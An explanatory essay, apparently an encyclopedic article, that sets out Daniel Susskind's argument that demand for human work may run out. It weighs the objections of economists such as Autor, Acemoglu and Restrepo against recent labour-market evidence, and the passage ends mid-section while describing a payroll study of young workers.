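# Criticisms of Daniel Susskind's technological unemployment thesis and his replies

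## Susskind's case that demand for human work may run out

Technological unemployment arises when machines replace people faster than the economy finds other uses for their labour. John Maynard Keynes popularised the term in 1930, though he said little about how it would happen. In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, feared that computers and robots would drive people out of economic life, as cars and tractors had driven out horses. Few economists agreed with him then.

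Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London and Oxford, took up Leontief's fear in his book *A World Without Work* (2020). He argues that machines will keep taking over tasks until there may not be enough well-paid work for everyone who wants it. His proposed remedies include a conditional basic income, a payment to members of a community who meet set conditions. Critics object that technology creates work as well as destroying it, that people have raised the same alarm for two centuries without cause, that employment figures do not match his predictions, and that his remedy is wrong or unworkable.

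Susskind argues that machines are gradually taking on more kinds of task. This displaces workers from those tasks and shrinks the range of tasks in which technology can raise the demand for workers. He adds that no economic law guarantees that the tasks left to people will employ everyone at a sufficient wage, so demand for human work may fall short at some point this century. To refute this argument, a critic has to show that machines will stop advancing, or that the remaining tasks, together with any new ones, will always create enough demand for human work. Evidence that technology has so far created more work than it destroyed does not refute the argument, because Susskind agrees that it has.

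### The routine boundary and its failure

Susskind reasons about tasks rather than jobs. A lawyer or a nurse does many different tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them. Susskind (2021), in *Technological Unemployment*, a draft chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, explains why economists needed this change. Their older models treated output as a single function of labour and capital, and technology could only make one or both more productive. A later version split workers into high-skilled and low-skilled. In that version, new technology could widen the pay gap but could not lower anyone's wage in absolute terms. These models rule out technological unemployment by assumption. In the task-based approach, workers and machines compete to perform tasks, which combine to make goods. A new machine can therefore make a worker better at one task and displace her from another.

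David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane popularized this approach in 2003 and added a theory of what machines can do. They held that machines could perform "routine" tasks and would struggle with the others. By their definition, a task is routine if the people who perform it can explain how they do it. Programmers of the time wrote rules for machines to follow, so they could not automate a task if nobody could state its rules.

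Susskind (2020) described one such system in a talk at the Oxford Martin School. Between 1986 and 1988 his father, Richard Susskind, worked with the leading expert on the Latent Damage Act, a difficult British statute, to turn the expert's knowledge into a vast tree of yes-or-no questions that fitted on two floppy disks. Nobody could have done the same with Garry Kasparov's chess, because Kasparov could not have explained how he chose his moves.

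The hypothesis explained why, from the 1980s onwards, pay and employment shares in many countries grew for the most and least skilled jobs and shrank for those in the middle. Jobs in the middle consisted largely of routine tasks, while those at the two ends relied on judgement, dexterity or dealing with people, which nobody knew how to write down.

Then machines began to do things on the wrong side of the line. Economists had listed driving a car, making a medical diagnosis and identifying a bird from a glimpse as non-routine, and engineers automated each of them to some degree. Susskind's favourite case is a Stanford system that judges from a photograph whether a freckle is cancerous, and does so as accurately as 21 dermatologists. No doctor gave it rules. It found patterns in 129,450 past cases. (Some of its makers later worried that it had partly learned to detect the rulers that doctors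 lay beside suspicious marks. Susskind notes the problem and replies that the system still seemed to outperform doctors on photographs it had not seen.)

Susskind told Andy Fitch, who interviewed him about the book, that the economists' mistake was not simply bad luck. They had assumed that a machine must copy the way a person does a task, but by then engineers had stopped trying to build machines that way. He calls this change in engineering the "pragmatist revolution".

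This part of his case has grown stronger with time. In 2021 he conceded that no driverless car could yet manage without some human attention. In an April 2026 lecture at Gresham College in London with the same title as his book, *A World Without Work*, Susskind (2026) said that software already drives more safely and efficiently than people in some parts of the world.

Susskind describes a trend he calls task encroachment, in which machines "gradually, but relentlessly" take over more and more of the tasks that people do. He does not replace the old limit on what machines can do with a new one. He compares people who try to fix such limits to the painters of the Forth Bridge, who according to legend had to start again as soon as they finished. Recent economic models allow for task encroachment by arranging all tasks along a spectrum, with a movable cut-off between those that machines perform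 and those that people perform.

Ability alone does not fix the cut-off. As Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, points out, there are robots that fold laundry more productively than people, yet households hire cleaners because the robots cost too much. In symbols, suppose a worker earns *w* an hour and completes *a* units of a task in that time, while a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *m*. An employer saves money by using the machine when

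*r*/*m* < *w*/*a*.

Encroachment means that this inequality comes to hold for more and more tasks. A worker can sometimes reverse the inequality by accepting a lower *w*, which is one reason Susskind worries as much about pay as about the number of jobs. Susskind thinks encroachment comes as close to a law as anything in economic history, but it doesn't establish how fast machines will take over tasks or when demand for labour should start to fall.

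### Two forces, and how encroachment acts on both

Technology lowers the demand for human work by displacing people from tasks (the substituting force) and raises it at tasks that machines have not taken over (the complementing force). Whether total demand rises or falls depends on which force is stronger, and since the Industrial Revolution the complementing force has been stronger. In Susskind's account, people who feared mass unemployment in the past recognized the substituting force but overlooked or underrated the complementing one.

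Encroachment strengthens the substituting force almost by definition. Susskind's own contribution is the claim that it also weakens the complementing force, which he argues separately for each of that force's three channels.

The first channel is the productivity effect. A satnav makes a taxi driver better at finding unfamiliar streets, and a spreadsheet lets an accountant take on harder calculations. If customers get lower prices or better service, they buy more, and demand for drivers and accountants rises. But this helps workers only while they can do the task more cheaply than a machine. Susskind's example is the candle-maker. People were once the best choice for making candles, but machines now make them, so a candle-maker's productivity no longer affects the demand for candle-makers. Similarly, a satnav won't raise demand for taxi drivers once cars drive themselves.

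He tells a similar story about chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov took comfort in the idea that a person and a computer together would beat any computer alone, and the result of an open online tournament in 2005 supported it. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero trained against itself for a day and then played a hundred games against the best existing chess program without losing one, and a human partner now had nothing to add. Susskind concludes that "human plus machine" wins only until the machine can do whatever the human was contributing. He acknowledges in *What will remain for people to do* that chess also provides evidence against him. The game is more popular than ever because audiences want to watch people play it.

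Economists have also relied heavily on the bigger-pie effect, in which productivity raises incomes, people spend more, and somebody has to produce what they buy. They have had good reason to, since the British economy grew 113-fold between 1700 and 2000. Susskind accepts that incomes and spending will keep rising, but argues that the extra spending need not reach workers, because machines may meet the demand more cheaply. British farms produce about five times what they did in 1860 with roughly a tenth of the workers, and British factories produce some 150 percent more than in 1948 with 60 percent fewer workers.

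The last channel is the changing-pie effect. As people grow richer they want different things, and workers who leave old industries find work in new ones. British workers moved from farms to factories to offices, and nobody in the 1780s could have foreseen the National Health Service. Susskind again replies that new goods bring new tasks, but people need not be the best choice for them. In 1964 the most valuable American company, AT&T, had 758,611 employees, whereas Apple had 132,000 when it held that place in 2018. He also cites research finding that industries created since 2000 employed only half a percent of American workers a decade later.

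These figures are less persuasive than the reasoning they illustrate. The farm and factory numbers show that an industry can grow while it sheds workers, not that a whole economy can, and in both cases the displaced workers found jobs elsewhere. Apple's payroll leaves out everyone who works for its suppliers or writes software for its phones. A study by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Susskind cites in the handbook chapter, supports his case more directly because it covers the whole economy. They estimated that between 1990 and 2007 each additional industrial robot per thousand American workers cut the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, a small loss from a single technology.

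All three replies challenge what Susskind calls the superiority assumption, the belief that people will remain the best choice for whatever tasks are newly in demand. Economists have long said that demand for labour derives from demand for goods. Susskind adds that employers want workers only where workers are the most efficient means of doing the tasks needed to produce those goods. If he is right, growth no longer guarantees work, but work will not necessarily decline. Fewer human tasks could still employ everybody if people spent enough on them, and his argument does not establish how much they will spend.

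### Work out of reach and work that runs out

Susskind distinguishes two ways people might lose work to machines. In one, frictional technological unemployment, there are enough jobs, but displaced people cannot or will not take them. He compares these people to Tantalus in the Greek myth, surrounded by fruit and water that moved away whenever he reached for them.

Susskind identifies three mismatches that keep people from available work, including mismatches of skills and place. In a skills mismatch, people lack the training for the jobs. Governments have long responded with more schooling, but in his February Gresham lecture, *Work, Out of Reach*, Susskind (2026) thinks this response is nearing its limits because countries find it hard to get more than 90 percent of people through secondary school or more than half through university. In a place mismatch, the jobs are somewhere else. Wages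 in the best-paid parts of Britain are almost twice those in the worst-paid.

In an identity mismatch, people stay out of work to protect their idea of who they are. Half of South Korea's unemployed are college graduates, and Susskind suspects that some are holding out for work that suits their education. He also mentions reports that American men who lost factory jobs would rather not work than enter fields such as nursing, where women hold 92.2 percent of the jobs.

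Structural technological unemployment is a shortage of demand for human work that would remain even if all those mismatches were solved. Susskind treats it as the far end of a range. When demand for labour falls, pay, security and status can all worsen before jobs disappear, and at the extreme some people could earn so little that they prefer not to work. His thesis therefore covers more than unemployment, and low unemployment alone is not enough to refute it, since weak demand might lower wages instead. But Susskind needs some way to tell weak demand from the other causes of low pay, and the distinction between the two kinds of unemployment does not provide one.

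Susskind also does not claim, as many readers assume, that machines will do everything. He cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but he says his argument does not depend on their being right. Some tasks may prove impossible to automate, or not worth the cost. Law and custom may reserve others for people, and customers may prefer a human tailor or nurse. He expects a slow "withering" of demand for human work, not a sudden collapse.

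He also does not say that most people will lose their work. In the handbook chapter he calls that question a distraction, because a society in which even 15 to 20 percent of people lacked well-paid work would already face serious trouble. He offers the figure as an example, not a forecast. Summaries of *A World without Work* tend to omit these limits. Louis Caruana, for instance, presents technological unemployment in his review as unavoidable and the remaining jobs as out of reach for "most workers".

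### From 2020 to 2026

Susskind has sometimes put the point more strongly than his argument allows. In the Oxford talk, a week after the book came out, he said there would not be enough well-paid work for everyone in the twenty-first century. But in the same talk he expected the complementing force to prevail in almost all economies "for the next decade or so".

In the handbook draft of September 2021, Susskind makes a more careful case to economists. He argues that their newest models finally allow for a lasting fall in demand for labour, and that the more hopeful results depend on assuming that any new tasks will suit people better than machines. He restates the idea of encroachment in *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023). In *What will remain for people to do*, he supposes that machines outperform people at every economically useful task. He argues that some work would still be left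 for people, partly because of comparative advantage, but doubts that it would necessarily pay a living wage.

Susskind restates the whole argument in his Gresham lectures. In *The Economics of Work and Technology*, Susskind (2025) calls the period since the Industrial Revolution the "Age of Labour", in which there has always been enough work to go round. In February 2026 he said technological unemployment would be mainly frictional for "the next five to ten years". In April he discussed structural technological unemployment, which he asked his audience to treat as a possible but not inevitable scenario.

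So his conclusion has softened from a plain "no" to a possibility, even though he now takes the prospect of much more capable AI more seriously. He told Fitch he was sceptical that artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as wide-ranging as a person's, would arrive any time soon. In the April lecture, Susskind discounted AI companies' promises of such a machine within a decade, because the companies profit from making those promises, but he still took them seriously. He pointed to the money and talent going into the field, and to progress so fast that researchers struggle to devise tests hard enough to measure it.

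Susskind's timetable has also slipped a little. The decade he allowed in 2020 would end around 2030, and the period he gave in February 2026 ends between 2031 and 2036. Plentiful work in 2026 matches his 2020 forecast, so it is not evidence against him, but neither does it support his structural claim, which nobody can check until the 2030s on his own dates.

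## Objections from complementarity, new kinds of work and comparative advantage

Economists who disagree with Susskind's structural claim mostly argue about whether anything will reliably restore demand for human work as machines take over tasks.

### Complementarity and the lump of labour

David Autor of MIT, one of the economists behind the routine-task hypothesis, published a well-known objection in 2015, five years before *A World Without Work*. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* he argued that journalists and expert commentators exaggerate how far machines replace people and overlook how much they raise skilled workers' productivity, their pay and the demand for them. When a machine makes some of a job's tasks cheaper, the remaining tasks often become more valuable.

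AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* takes a similar view but goes further, arguing that workers as a whole do best if AI far surpasses people at the jobs it takes over. Lower prices then raise demand for the work that machines can't yet do. If software replaces draughtsmen but costs almost as much as they did, the draughtsmen lose their jobs and hardly anyone else gains. But if the software makes drawings nearly free, people commission more buildings, and bricklayers, whom no machine can yet replace, can charge more.

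Sceptics often add that fears of automation rest on the lump of labour fallacy, the idea that there is a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does is lost to people. The British economist David Schloss coined the phrase in 1891. Sceptics usually appeal to the bigger-pie effect, arguing that richer people always want more. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, recalled that at MIT in the 1970s the "stupid people" thought automation would make the jobs disappear.

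Susskind expects the total amount of work to grow, though not necessarily the part that people do, so he does not assume that the amount of work is fixed (the lump of labour fallacy). He makes this point in the handbook chapter as a comment on the economics literature in general, quoting both Autor and Summers, and not as a reply to anyone who had accused him of the fallacy.

The reply answers the charge, and Autor now concedes the main point. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) write that Schloss's argument "is not as ironclad as it may appear". Labour's total income is its share of national income multiplied by national income, so workers gain in step with growth only if that share stays constant. It roughly did for much of the twentieth century, but in the United States it has fallen by about six percentage points since the early 2000s.

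Such a fast fall is hard to explain with older models of production but possible in task models, and machines have sometimes displaced people from a task very quickly. As AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city between 1920 and 1940, employment of local telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade. Autor and his co-authors cite Susskind for the extreme case, "asymptotic task encroachment", in which labour's share approaches zero, and treat it as a real possibility within the theory.

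Susskind's reply is weaker against the argument from complementarity. He shows that complementarity can end, as it did in chess, but not that it will end soon across the economy. As long as production needs something that machines can't supply cheaply, better machines raise the value of the people who can supply it. Susskind doesn't estimate how long such bottlenecks will last or how many people they would employ.

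### New job titles since 1940

The economy also keeps producing new tasks, and Autor has criticised Susskind by name on this point, though only in a sentence. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) cites Susskind's book as an example of the view that automation pushes workers into an ever-narrower range of activities. It argues that history suggests the opposite, since jobs in farming, textiles and mining dwindled while people found a growing variety of work in medicine, software, finance and entertainment.

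To measure this, the economists used an index of some 30,000 occupational titles that US Census Bureau staff use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. When coders keep meeting a title that fits no existing entry, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The economists compared successive editions from 1930 to 2018 and kept the added titles that seemed to mark a new specialty rather than a rewording. "Airplane designer" entered the index in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010. Some people did these jobs earlier, but too few for the Bureau to list them separately. Many of the additions are new specialties within old trades, such as "solar photovoltaic electrician".

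The economists estimate that roughly 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties added since 1940. The figure was 74 percent for professionals and 46 percent for production workers. These figures are approximate because the Bureau does not report how many people hold each title. The economists assumed that if a tenth of the titles in an occupation were new, a tenth of its workers held them.

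They then looked for the source of new work by comparing the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. They counted a patent as augmentation if it resembled what the occupation produces. For example, they matched a method for strengthening fingernails to the occupation that includes nail technicians. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers do, as when they matched a mail-processing machine to mail handlers. A patent could count as both.

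Economists found that new job titles appeared where technology did more to augment workers. Automation brought no new titles and reduced employment in the occupations exposed to it. The economists found the same pattern when they used technological breakthroughs from two decades earlier to separate cause from effect.

Some of their results support Susskind's argument. Automation appears to have eroded demand for labour more strongly since 1980 than in the four decades before, while augmentation has not raised it any more strongly. The authors caution that their measures are too coarse to settle this. Before 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. Since then, most has been in well-paid professions, followed by low-paid services. For workers without a college education, new specialties in personal and health services have largely replaced middle-paid ones.

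*New Frontiers* is strong evidence that automation has not so far confined people to a shrinking range of work. But Susskind's argument is about the future, and the paper's index is a limited guide to that because it records only the new tasks that people took up. If a new product created tasks that went straight to machines, no job title would appear, and Autor and his co-authors acknowledge that they can't measure such tasks. So a count of job titles can't show what fraction of new tasks people get, which is what the superiority assumption is about.

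The 60 percent figure may also be too high. For their 2026 article, the same four economists counted new jobs directly, using the job titles that individuals had written on the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey. They found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970, compared with about a third under the older method. The same correction may not apply to the 60 percent figure, which goes back to 1940 and so includes specialties that have had more time to attract workers. The economists were also cautious about which jobs they counted as new in the direct count.

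The follow-up also has evidence on pay, which matters more to Susskind's thesis than the number of new titles. People in new specialties earned about 1.8 percent more than similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, and 3.8 percent more where the specialty was linked to new technology. The premium was nearly 5 percent for titles introduced between 2000 and 2018, but there was none for titles from the 1970s. Autor and his co-authors think the premium reflects scarce expertise and fades as more people acquire it. In that case, new work can support wages this way only if it keeps coming. Younger and better-educated people also hold a disproportionate share of new work, so it may do little for people displaced by machines.

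Susskind's evidence about the new economy is weaker. He compares AT&T with Apple, and the handbook chapter adds Microsoft, which had 131,000 employees in 2019. But AT&T ran most of the American telephone network as a monopoly in 1964, so it employed nearly all of its industry's workers, while Apple and Microsoft employ a much smaller share of theirs. New work also doesn't appear mainly at technology companies, as the nail technicians and sommeliers in the census index show.

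Autor made a similar point at a *New York Times* round table in February 2026, according to a blog summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2026). Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, had remarked how few people work at AI companies relative to the money invested in them. Autor replied that Silicon Valley has never employed many people, yet its rise over three decades coincided with strong employment growth. His reply applies equally to Susskind's headcounts. To support the claim about new tasks, Susskind would have to count the tasks that a technology such as smartphones created across the economy and show how many went to machines.

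### Cheap labour, new tasks and horses

New work appeared in the past, but that doesn't explain why it should keep appearing. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo proposed a reason in a 2018 model, in which innovators can either automate existing tasks or create new, more complex ones. People have the comparative advantage in the new tasks, meaning that less other output is lost when people perform them than when machines do. Automation displaces workers and makes labour cheaper relative to machines, which makes further automation less profitable and inventing tasks for people more profitable. The new tasks then raise demand for labour again. When the economy grows steadily, automation and the creation of new tasks proceed at the same pace.

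The same model allows a worse outcome, the "horse equilibrium", in which technology impoverishes workers. The name recalls Leontief's comparison of workers with horses. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the comparison fails because displaced people can move to complex new tasks, whereas horses could only pull loads.

Susskind replies to them in the handbook chapter, although they had not been writing about him. He points out that the model assumes, without showing, that people will have the comparative advantage in new tasks. He then asks why nobody created new tasks for horses. Displaced horses became cheap too, so the model implies that somebody should have had a reason to find a use for them. He answers that horses had no abilities left that were useful alongside machines, at any price. He thinks it reasonable to assume that people still have plenty of such abilities, but expects the assumption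 to become less safe as machines improve.

He is right about the assumption, and the example of horses shows that low cost alone won't create work. But it is not evidence that people are close to the same point. People can learn new skills, and they are also customers, who may prefer to buy from one another.

The patent evidence is also inconclusive. New job titles followed augmentation and not automation, so the evidence gives no sign that displacement itself prompts new work in the same occupation. But the incentive to create new work in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model works through wages in the whole economy, and a comparison between occupations could easily miss it. They have since warned that markets may automate too much, so they no longer rely on this incentive alone.

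### What comparative advantage would pay

Even if machines become better than people at every task, economists still have a reason to expect people to work: comparative advantage, an old idea from trade theory. Susskind illustrates it by imagining that the footballer Lionel Messi is also the world's fastest knitter. Messi should still play football and leave the knitting to others, because each hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's income.

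An invented example shows what this implies for pay. A machine costs $20 an hour and in that time can produce either 100 designs or 10 units of care. A person can produce either one design or one unit of care in an hour. The machine gives up 10 designs for each unit of care it provides, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in care, even though the machine is ten times as productive at it.

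But the machine can supply care at $2 a unit, so a customer who doesn't mind which of them provides it won't pay a person more. Rearranging the earlier inequality, which showed when a machine saves an employer money, gives the highest wage at which a person can keep a task:

*w* ≤ *r* × *a*/*m*.

For care this gives $20 × 1/10, or $2 an hour, and for design only $0.20. The ceiling moves with the price of the machine:

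| Cost of a machine-hour | Most a person can earn per hour from care | Most a person can earn per hour from design |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | $2 |
| $20 | $2 | $0.20 |
| $2 | $0.20 | $0.02 |

The top row is the hopeful case, in which machines are scarce. Their owners put them to the most valuable uses and charge accordingly, which raises what people can earn. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper by a Yale economist who reasons this way. He argues that a person's skill is worth whatever the computing power needed to replace it could have earned elsewhere. Computing power goes first to work that growth depends on, such as energy and science, leaving people with work such as hospitality, customer support and crafts. If computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, average wages end up higher than they were before such advanced AI, though labour's role in the economy shrinks.

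Even in the bottom row, the carer need not be poor. When the price of a machine-hour falls from $20 to $2, the designs and care that machines produce also fall to a tenth of their earlier price, so a carer earning $0.20 an hour can buy as much of them as she could before on $2. She can buy less of anything that machines do not make cheaper, such as land, and of anything that needs a lot of land, such as housing. Whether she ends up poorer therefore depends partly on whether anything besides computing power and skill is scarce.

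Labour's share of income can fall while workers' total income rises. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario in which labour's share drops from 60 to 45 percent by 2030 and economic growth reaches 15 percent a year. Workers' total income would still rise if the economy grew by more than a third over the period. But nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed and would not share in the gain.

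In his 2025 paper on what will remain for people to do, Susskind gives two reasons besides comparative advantage to expect human work. The first is preference, since people may value a thing because a person made it, admire a human achievement, or want somebody to feel for them. He thinks machines are good at detecting emotions but have made no progress at feeling them. The second is moral, since some people believe that a person ought to decide a serious criminal sentence or pull the trigger of a weapon, however well a machine might do it.

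He then questions whether any of this would be enough. Comparative advantage guarantees people a task but not a living wage. In his own model, machines force people into a shrinking set of tasks until wages fall to zero, though he acknowledges that other economists' models give more optimistic results under different assumptions. Tastes may also change, and patients who now want a human doctor may stop caring once a machine is good enough. He thinks the moral reasons would last only among people who would hold to them no matter how much better the machine's results became.

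Susskind is right about comparative advantage. The ceiling on wages in the example can fall below the cost of living, which is roughly what happened to horses when their work became worth less than their feed. His model shows that wages can fall to zero, but it doesn't show that this is likely.

Susskind's doubts about the preference for human work are less convincing. The price of machines limits a worker's pay only if a machine can supply the same thing. If a customer wants care from a human being, a machine can't supply it, and the carer's pay depends instead on how much customers will spend and how many other people want the job. Human chess still draws audiences but supports few professionals, and a preference for human work might likewise create well-paid jobs for a few people and leave the rest looking for work.

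### Autor's position in 2026

Autor has moved closer to Susskind in what he thinks could happen than in what he expects to happen. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect of automation on a job depends on which of its tasks are automated. They compare two kinds of clerk whose work looked equally easy to computerise forty years ago. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks. Fewer people could do the remaining work, and wages rose by 39 percent while employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, so more people could do the job. Their wages fell by 13 percent and their numbers grew by 175 percent.

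Losing tasks can raise pay in one job and employment in another, which complicates Susskind's idea of task encroachment. But both effects come from changes in who is qualified for a job, so they provide little evidence about demand for human work as a whole.

Autor and Thompson also reject what they call the "lump of expertise fallacy", the belief that there is only so much new expertise to master. Susskind's answer to the lump of labour charge also works here, because expertise may grow without people supplying it. Autor and Thompson partly concede this, saying that demand for new expertise may not grow fast enough to make up for the losses, and that it usually benefits different people from those who lost out.

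They are "highly confident" that most adults in 2030 will have jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. In one of their two long-run scenarios, human labour has lost all its scarcity value, most people have nothing to sell, and democracy may not survive, though they do not say how likely this is. Susskind expects mainly frictional technological unemployment for the next five to ten years, so the two sides differ little about the near future.

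At the February round table on what would happen if labour became unnecessary, Korinek took the position nearest to Susskind's. He warned that although employment and wages rose after past inventions, they might not after the next one. Natasha Sarin of Yale thought AI was unlikely to reduce overall employment. Autor argued that the AI companies could succeed without ending work for most people, because new technologies also create entire industries. He added that the transition might not be easy, since working-class living standards took about five decades to start rising in the Industrial Revolution.

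He was more definite at a *Wall Street Journal* panel in June. The MIT News article *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?* reports that he said he did not expect a world in which human judgement, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value. Susskind could agree, because his thesis requires only that their value fall too low to give everyone a decent living.

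## Objections from history and labour-market evidence

### The record of false alarms

People have feared for centuries that machines would leave them without work. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Elizabeth I refused a patent for an automated knitting machine in 1589 because she thought it would make beggars of her subjects. Luddites smashed machines during the Industrial Revolution. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer who later won a Nobel prize, predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could. Neither his prediction nor the earlier fears came true.

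Susskind accepts this record. In a September 2025 lecture, *Automation Anxiety*, he showed that British unemployment rose and fell between 1760 and 1900 but machines never left a large group of people permanently out of work (Susskind, 2025). He thinks the alarmists overlooked the complementing force, but he denies that this force must always outweigh the substitution of machines for workers.

Susskind is right that the historical record can't show that people will stay the best choice for new tasks. But a Luddite could also have argued that the old balance need not last, and would have been wrong for two centuries. Susskind therefore has to show that today's machines differ from earlier ones in a way that weakens the complementing force.

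A recent false alarm about radiologists is especially awkward for Susskind. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them because AI would outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI has since spread through medical imaging, and American regulators have cleared more than 500 products. Yet demand for radiologists has grown, partly because the population is ageing, and some hospitals have backlogs of more than a month. In *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book that the Chicago article draws on, the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue that most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to be done together. A radiologist, for example, reads the scan, checks it against the patient's history, decides how urgent it is and signs the report.

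Susskind can accept all this. But Hinton was wrong about the job even though he was largely right about the task, and Susskind has no way to predict when machines will take over enough of a job's tasks to replace the worker.

### The UnHerd review

A 2020 review of *A World Without Work* in the British online magazine UnHerd praised the book's clarity but attacked its evidence. The reviewer mainly argues that tools have always made skilled tasks routine. He or she cites a former colleague who could draw a nearly perfect square freehand, which took talent and practice, though anybody can draw one with a ruler. Cameras and record players also do work that once required a painter or a musician.

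The reviewer argues that if this has gone on for millennia while work stayed plentiful, Susskind has to show that AI has made it happen faster than ever before, and he doesn't. Progress may even have slowed. People still do their own ironing, and washing machines, vacuum cleaners and central heating changed the lives of the reviewer's grandmothers far more than any recent invention has changed life at home.

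Susskind's argument doesn't require task encroachment to speed up. If machines kept taking tasks at a steady pace and also took most of the new ones, human work would still shrink. But the reviewer has found a gap in the argument, because work was plentiful when encroachment went on at its old pace. To fill it, Susskind points to the kinds of tasks machines now perform, including many that economists had expected people to keep. The ironing example is weak evidence against him, because a robot that irons, like one that folds laundry, may cost too much.

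The reviewer also holds that "Creativity requires consciousness". AI does well at games with clear rules and at recognising patterns, but the reviewer sees no good grounds to expect that mindless methods can do most other human work. The reviewer adds that natural selection would hardly have produced consciousness if mindless processing worked just as well. Susskind replies, according to the review, that what matters is what a machine can do, not how it does it. Even if consciousness was the best solution evolution found, engineers may find another.

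Events have supported Susskind here. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Either creative mathematics does not require consciousness, or the AI is conscious and consciousness no longer sets human workers apart.

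The reviewer could reply that a computer can check a proof, so mathematics still resembles a game with clear rules, and success there is weaker evidence about work whose results are hard to judge. A critic could also say that solving a problem is not the same as understanding it, a view that Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal took of mathematics in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). This objection is weaker, because an employer who needs only the solution has no reason to pay extra for understanding.

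Finally, the reviewer asks for statistics, arguing that a revolution in work should bring lower employment and much faster productivity growth, and that outsourcing, offshoring and immigration better explain Susskind's figures on lost factory jobs. The reviewer concedes that the "killer facts" might still emerge and says the book offers a framework for testing them.

Other reviewers had fewer doubts about the evidence. In *Book of the Week 1*, Harford (2020) agreed that the line between routine and non-routine tasks was breaking down, and questioned only Susskind's idea that the state might give people a sense of purpose. Dialogue Review's *A world with vastly fewer jobs will threaten social order* cites labour's falling share of income to support his case.

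### Robots in American industry

Acemoglu and Restrepo's study of industrial robots, which Susskind cites, partly answers the demand for statistics. Simply comparing places with many and few robots would mislead, because a struggling industry might both buy robots and lay off workers. To avoid this problem, their NBER paper, *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, uses data on how fast 19 industries adopted robots in other countries between 1990 and 2007. It combines these data with the location of those industries in the United States to estimate each local labour market's exposure. Problems in an American town do not cause foreign firms to buy robots, so a link between exposure and local job losses probably means that robots caused the losses. The most exposed places had also followed similar trends to other places before 1990.

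MIT Sloan reports that adding one robot to a local area reduced employment there by about six jobs. The national loss was about 400,000 jobs.

These results support Susskind against the claim that technology always creates at least as much work as it destroys. The substituting force was stronger than the complementing force for this technology in this period. But the study does not show whether gains from other technologies made up for the loss, and it ends long before modern AI.

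### Jobs, productivity and pay in 2026

The latest US figures give little sign of a shortage of work. Unemployment fell to 4.0 percent in November 2026, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, and the labour force had shrunk by a million over the year, which could mean that people had given up looking for work. But Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, said in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that job growth had averaged 47,000 over three months, enough to hold unemployment steady when net immigration is near zero.

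British unemployment was 4.6 percent in the three months to September, according to Boursorama's *Royaume-Uni* (2026). Young people were doing worse, with 959,000 16- to 24-year-olds outside work, education and training, according to Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026). These figures do not show why people were out of work.

Productivity growth has not surged either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in the third quarter was 2.1 percent higher than a year before, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. By the UnHerd reviewer's test, the revolution has not arrived. This counts against anyone who expected mass unemployment by now, but Susskind did not expect it by now.

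The fall in labour's share of income seems to support Susskind's thesis better. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may become the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* in the International Business Times (December 2026). If machines were taking over tasks, one would expect the machines' owners to receive more of the income. But growing corporate power could have the same effect, and labour's share was already falling in the early 2000s, long before generative AI.

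Acemoglu's work on robots supports Susskind's argument, but he is sceptical about AI. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that firms would profitably automate only about 5 percent of tasks in the near term and that AI would raise productivity by about 0.55 percent over ten years. He thinks people should worry less about the end of all jobs and more about monopoly, displacement and inequality.

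### Young workers in exposed jobs

National totals can hide losses among particular workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such losses in records from ADP, a payroll company. They followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

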